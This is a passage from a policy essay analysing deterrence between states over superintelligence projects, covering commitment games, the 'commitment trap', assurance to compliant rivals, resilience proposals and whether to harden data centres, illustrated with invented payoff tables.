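Suppose one state binds itself to sabotage any superintelligence project. Another state is already running one, and binds itself to retaliate for any sabotage. These invented payoffs, with the saboteur's first, have the same structure as Chicken:

| | Builder stays free | Builder binds itself to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| **Saboteur stays free** | −15, 3 (they bargain) | −40, 10 (the project goes ahead) |
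| **Saboteur binds itself to attack** | 0, −5 (the builder stops) | −300, −300 (war) |

Either commitment would succeed on its own. Together they can cause a war that neither government would have chosen.

Unlike a driver without a steering wheel, the builder can still avoid the collision. It has promised to retaliate but not to continue, so it can shut the project down if it learns of the saboteur's commitment in time. But it might learn too late, not think its project counts as a superintelligence project, or be unable to stop. An American president, for example, might have to halt several private companies that wanted to carry on.

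Each side does best by committing first. The saboteur then gets 0 instead of −15, and the builder gets 10 instead of 3. Committing second is also worse than having no commitments, so a government that would be content to bargain may still rush to commit for fear that its rival is about to. It should hesitate if there is much chance that both will commit simultaneously. With these numbers, the saboteur should commit only if it thinks the chance that the builder is doing the same is below about 5 percent. For the builder, the limit is about 2 percent.

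Two governments that rush to commit are more likely to collide, with both ending up committed, because each needs time to notice and believe the other's commitment. Suppose each picks a random moment in the coming year to commit, and does so unless it sees that the other already has. If each needs two weeks to recognise the other's commitment, they will collide about 7.5 percent of the time. If a crisis forces both to choose a moment within the next four weeks, they will collide 75 percent of the time. A secret commitment, like the Soviet Perimeter system, raises the risk further because the other side may never see it.

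A government could announce its commitment in advance, with a date on which it takes effect. That would give its rival time to adjust, but the rival would also know how long it had to commit first. Weaker commitments are safer if the two governments make conflicting ones, since both can still back down with some damage to their reputations. But being able to back down also makes their threats less of a deterrent.

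### The commitment trap

Governments can also bind themselves more tightly than they intend. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) examines the American policy of "calculated ambiguity" about chemical and biological attacks. Officials deliberately didn't say how they would respond, but didn't rule out nuclear weapons. In 1996 the defense secretary, William Perry, said the response to a chemical attack would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating".

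Sagan accepted that this policy might make an attack less likely. But if an attack came anyway, the president would be more likely to feel compelled to use nuclear weapons. In *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, a later exchange about the article, Sagan called this a "commitment trap".

A threat can succeed as a deterrent and still increase the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the threat there is a 10 percent chance of a chemical attack, and a 10 percent chance that the president would respond to one with nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear use is then 1 percent. If the threat cuts the chance of an attack to 4 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 60 percent, the chance of nuclear use rises to 2.4 percent.

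A president who threatened to attack a rival's data centres could fall into the same trap. In the earlier example of a missile attack, the government would lose 40 by letting the project succeed and 68 on average by attacking, so it wouldn't attack. If it had made a threat, backing down might lose it another 30 in reputation, for a total of 70, and attacking would then look slightly better. A commitment is supposed to change the choice in this way, but once deterrence has failed, it only pushes the president towards the worse outcome.

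Hendrycks and Khoja regard ambiguity as an asset. It does leave a government some freedom to choose its response, but Sagan's argument suggests that it leaves less than officials might expect. An audience that has heard a president promise a devastating response may not accept that the president kept every option open.

The same problem arose over Ukraine, when some experts wanted the United States to answer Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats with one at least as explicit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putin’s Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap* warned that if President Biden made such a threat and Putin still used a nuclear weapon, Biden would essentially have to respond in kind or lose credibility with enemies and allies.

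Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says the past decade offers abundant examples of American and Russian leaders who didn't carry out their threats. He adds that leaders generally dislike rigid commitments because they value room for manoeuvre. The commitment trap therefore makes leaders more likely to carry out a threat but doesn't force them to. The more often they back down, the less their threats deter.

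### When beliefs about AI change

A commitment also fixes a government's policy when the government may know very little. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AI to match humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and a few think it already does. A government that had based a binding threat on the older estimate might have drawn its red line in the wrong place.

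New evidence could also make superintelligence look less dangerous. Suppose a government now thinks a rival's success would cost it 40, but there is an even chance it will later learn that the loss would be only 10. Sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success. If the rival races anyway, these are the government's average losses:

| Cost of sabotage | Government that stayed free | Government that committed itself | Chance of deterring the rival that would justify committing |
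|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16.5 | 20 | More than 17.5% |
| 60 | 25 | 65 | More than about 62% |

The last column assumes that the threat deters nobody unless the government has committed itself. In the first row, the free government attacks only if the danger still looks large, while the committed one attacks in either case, so the loss of flexibility is fairly small. In the second row, where sabotage means something like a missile attack, the free government never attacks and the committed one always does. Commitment is therefore much harder to justify for drastic responses, even though they need it most.

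The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's complaint in 1957 that nobody would believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because the war would risk such a catastrophe. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Washington had begun to adopt "flexible response", which gave it options short of all-out war. It later negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, and Ferguson wants a similar détente over AI.

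MAIM's escalation ladder resembles flexible response, since a government with several mild options doesn't have to rely entirely on a severe one. This avoids many of the drawbacks of commitment. But a government that can always choose the mildest step may never take one that stops the project.

### Sparing a rival that complies

The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* explains that a state has to convince its target both that the threat is real and that complying will avert it. The second part is assurance, and it doesn't require the state to claim to be friendly. A rival that expects sabotage whether or not it complies may as well try to finish its project before the attack.

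The political scientist Reid Pauly thinks governments neglect assurance. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion*, he reports that American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances. He also describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise to withhold it less believable.

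This can make a stronger threat less effective. Suppose a rival can race for a prize worth 10 or comply by doing slower research worth 3. Sabotage would destroy either project and leave the rival with a loss of 5.

| | Chance of losing a racing project | Chance of losing a compliant project | Value of racing | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker threat | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 3 |
| Stronger threat | 60% | 30% | 1 | 0.6 |

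The rival complies under the weaker threat but races under the stronger one, because the stronger threat makes racing more dangerous but also makes complying too risky. This might happen if a government planted its means of sabotage throughout a rival's networks, or gave its officers standing permission to attack, and the rival doubted that the government would ever pull back. An automatic response prone to false alarms would also make complying too risky.

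Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies, and all three apply to AI. One is that the threatener may have other demands. South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up nuclear weapons in the 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue. China might likewise doubt that slowing its AI research would end American pressure, given the two countries' disputes over Taiwan and trade.

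Several states may also be making threats, so an American project that satisfied Beijing could still be a target for Moscow. A concession can also reveal information that leads to new demands. For example, an inspection that proves a data centre is harmless shows the inspectors how it works and where it is weak.

Iraq illustrates what happens when a target stops believing assurances that compliance will be rewarded. After the 1991 Gulf War, it destroyed its banned weapons programmes and let inspectors in, but it confessed only what it thought its enemies already knew. By the later 1990s, its leaders had concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose to defy the inspectors.

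In Pauly's account of Libya's 2003 decision to disarm, the invasion of Iraq and Saddam's capture made Muammar Qaddafi ask for more assurance, because he suspected that the United States and Britain would disarm him and then attack. The decision is usually attributed to fear, because it came months after the invasion. The two governments kept potential spoilers out of the talks and privately showed Qaddafi intelligence about his programme, so he could see that confessing would tell them little they didn't know. Eight years later their air forces helped to overthrow him, as any government considering a similar bargain over AI will know.

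Assurance isn't always decisive. Pauly accepts that Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under severe threats, even though no one tried to assure it. But Iran only partly complied, and moved some of the work into more deniable forms. The cases in Pauly's book are good evidence that targets worry about assurance, but they can't show how often it decides the outcome. The book studies in depth only four of at least 21 cases in which states threatened sanctions or force over nuclear proliferation.

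A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's project should therefore also bind itself to hold back if the rival complies. It could make a single demand and say publicly what would end the threat, as MIRI's draft treaty would require. It could also show the rival the evidence against it and persuade other states not to attack a compliant project. Some of these steps would weaken the threat, because sharing evidence can expose spies and a narrow demand doesn't cover other dangerous research.

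### Would restraint outlast superintelligence?

Promising not to attack a compliant rival's data centres isn't enough if the threatener keeps building superintelligence itself. The rival would give up its own project only to face a dominant opponent later. It would also need to believe that the threatener would use its superintelligence with restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that rivals would believe such a promise, and a government may lose its reasons for keeping the promise once it has superintelligence. Mueller observes that a state can reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable to punishment, but only if they expect to be able to punish it severely enough to matter.

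Nuclear weapons might preserve that vulnerability. Fearon points out in the same collection that North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. If superintelligence can't disarm a nuclear power, China could still punish a dominant America that broke its promise, which makes the promise more credible. But China would then also have less to fear from American superintelligence, and so less need for the promise.

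A government could try to make the promise last by giving others a continuing share in its project. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain Washington. He also finds that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. But a project that achieved superintelligence might no longer need its partners.

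Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might itself let countries make binding commitments. One version would be limits written into an AI's specification. If this worked, it could solve the problem of restraint, but it would also help governments make binding threats. The rival also needs a believable promise before superintelligence arrives, and the technology to make one may not exist by then.

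For now, a promise of restraint after victory seems too weak to be the only basis for a deterrence policy. A safer bargain would stop either side from getting far ahead, so that neither had to rely on the winner's good intentions.

### A pledge not to attack

Michael Mazarr would drop the threat of sabotage altogether. Under his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally pledge not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Washington could make the pledge official doctrine and be open about its military posture. It could also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to dominate others.

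This pledge is also a commitment, but it binds a state to restraint. Breaking it openly would embarrass the government that made it. A covert attack might go unnoticed, so the pledge would be weakest against the kind of sabotage states would find most tempting. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

The rest of the strategy is meant to work even if the promise fails. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI projects and dangerous uses of AI, and would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make itself less vulnerable by hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating parts of its AI infrastructure, and by preparing the rest of society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI accidents.

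*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) makes a related proposal, which also draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to quickly counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller present this as a way to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than as a way to win the race or slow it down.

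A large advantage of resilience over threats is that nobody has to believe a promise. A second data centre works as a backup whether or not the president is determined, and an attacker has to take it into account. In Fearon's terms, the government sinks costs instead of tying its hands. But it spends the money even if nobody was going to attack. Mueller adds that an AI industry has many weak points, so protecting most of them may achieve little if an attacker can find the rest. Private companies may also resist measures that slow them down.

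Neither strategy would stop a reckless project. If a rival loses control of a superintelligence, even a country with spare data centres and a strong power grid may not survive. Mazarr includes AI alignment and control in his idea of resilience, but a country can't align its rival's systems by improving its own. The risk that a rival will lose control is the best reason to keep some ability to sabotage its project, even for a government that doesn't fear foreign domination.

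### Should states harden their data centres?

MAIM's advice to leave AI projects open to sabotage is nearly the opposite. Hendrycks and colleagues model it on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences. If neither country could protect its cities, neither could expect to start a nuclear war and escape retaliation.

The analogy depends on whether a data centre is more like a city or a missile silo. During the Cold War, defending cities could look threatening because it might let a country attack without fearing retaliation. Protecting missiles was usually reassuring, because a country that could still retaliate after an attack had less reason to fire first. MAIM treats data centres like cities, while Mazarr treats them more like silos and compares resilience to the secure retaliatory forces that he thinks kept the peace.

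Neither comparison fits well. A protected missile does nothing until someone fires it, but a protected data centre can go on producing a more capable AI. Unlike MAIM, which preserves each side's ability to strike first, the treaty preserved each side's ability to strike back. It also restricted both countries by agreement, whereas a state that decides alone to leave its data centres exposed has no guarantee that others will do the same. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because the industry is large, has many redundant parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

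Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening can look like a bid for dominance. They say that if a rival hardens its project while refusing transparency and ignoring milder warnings, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. They think a race between secret, heavily protected projects would lead to panic.

How strongly hardening suggests that a state is seeking dominance depends on how many other states would also harden. Suppose one state in five is seeking dominance, and 90 percent of those states harden their projects. If only 10 percent of the others do, a state that hardens has about a 69 percent chance of seeking dominance. But if threats of sabotage lead 60 percent of the others to harden theirs as a precaution, the figure falls to 27 percent. MAIM's threats therefore make hardening weaker evidence of aggression, and a rival would learn more from a state's refusal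 of inspections.

Hardening can still provoke an attack by a government that isn't thinking about its rival's motives at all. Suppose sabotage costs 15, and hardening would cut its chance of success from 60 to 30 percent. What happens depends on how much the potential saboteur expects to lose if the project succeeds:

| Expected loss if the project succeeds | Worth attacking before hardening? | Worth attacking afterwards? | Effect of hardening |
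|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 25 | No | No | Insurance against a mistake |
| Between 25 and 50 | Yes | No | Prevents an attack if finished in time, but gives the saboteur a reason to hurry |
| More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Makes the attack less likely to succeed |

A government that expected to lose 40 by waiting would lose 31 on average by attacking before the work at a rival's data centre was finished. If it saw construction crews there, it would know that time was running out. In the last row, it might also turn to more violent methods that could still get through.

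The expected loss depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive earlier in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries and factories make its products, so an advantage might take years to matter. He also thinks developers will need new kinds of models. If he is right, a country that falls behind can recover, and protecting data centres is mostly harmless.

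Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They note that most leading AI companies are planning for such an acceleration, and argue that states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. If they are right, resilience may only delay a country's defeat. The country's rivals would then want every frontier project to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

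The measured acceleration of research at Anthropic is some evidence against the assumption of slow progress, but faster research does not necessarily bring a sudden military advantage. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could overturn his analysis.

The risk of fortifying data centres depends on the rival's view of AI progress as well as the builder's, because the rival decides whether to attack. An American government that expected gradual progress might fortify its data centres as a precaution. If Chinese leaders expected a sudden leap, they could see the construction as their last warning before it. The United States would need to know what Chinese leaders believed before it started building.

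Governments needn't wait for an answer before doing everything else on Mazarr's list. Mueller notes that many resilience measures threaten nobody, and that being able to identify attackers seems desirable under any strategy. Better hospitals, backup power for homes and stronger cyber defences for banks wouldn't help anyone reach superintelligence first. Resilience measures conflict with MAIM mainly when they protect the few sites that could help someone do so.
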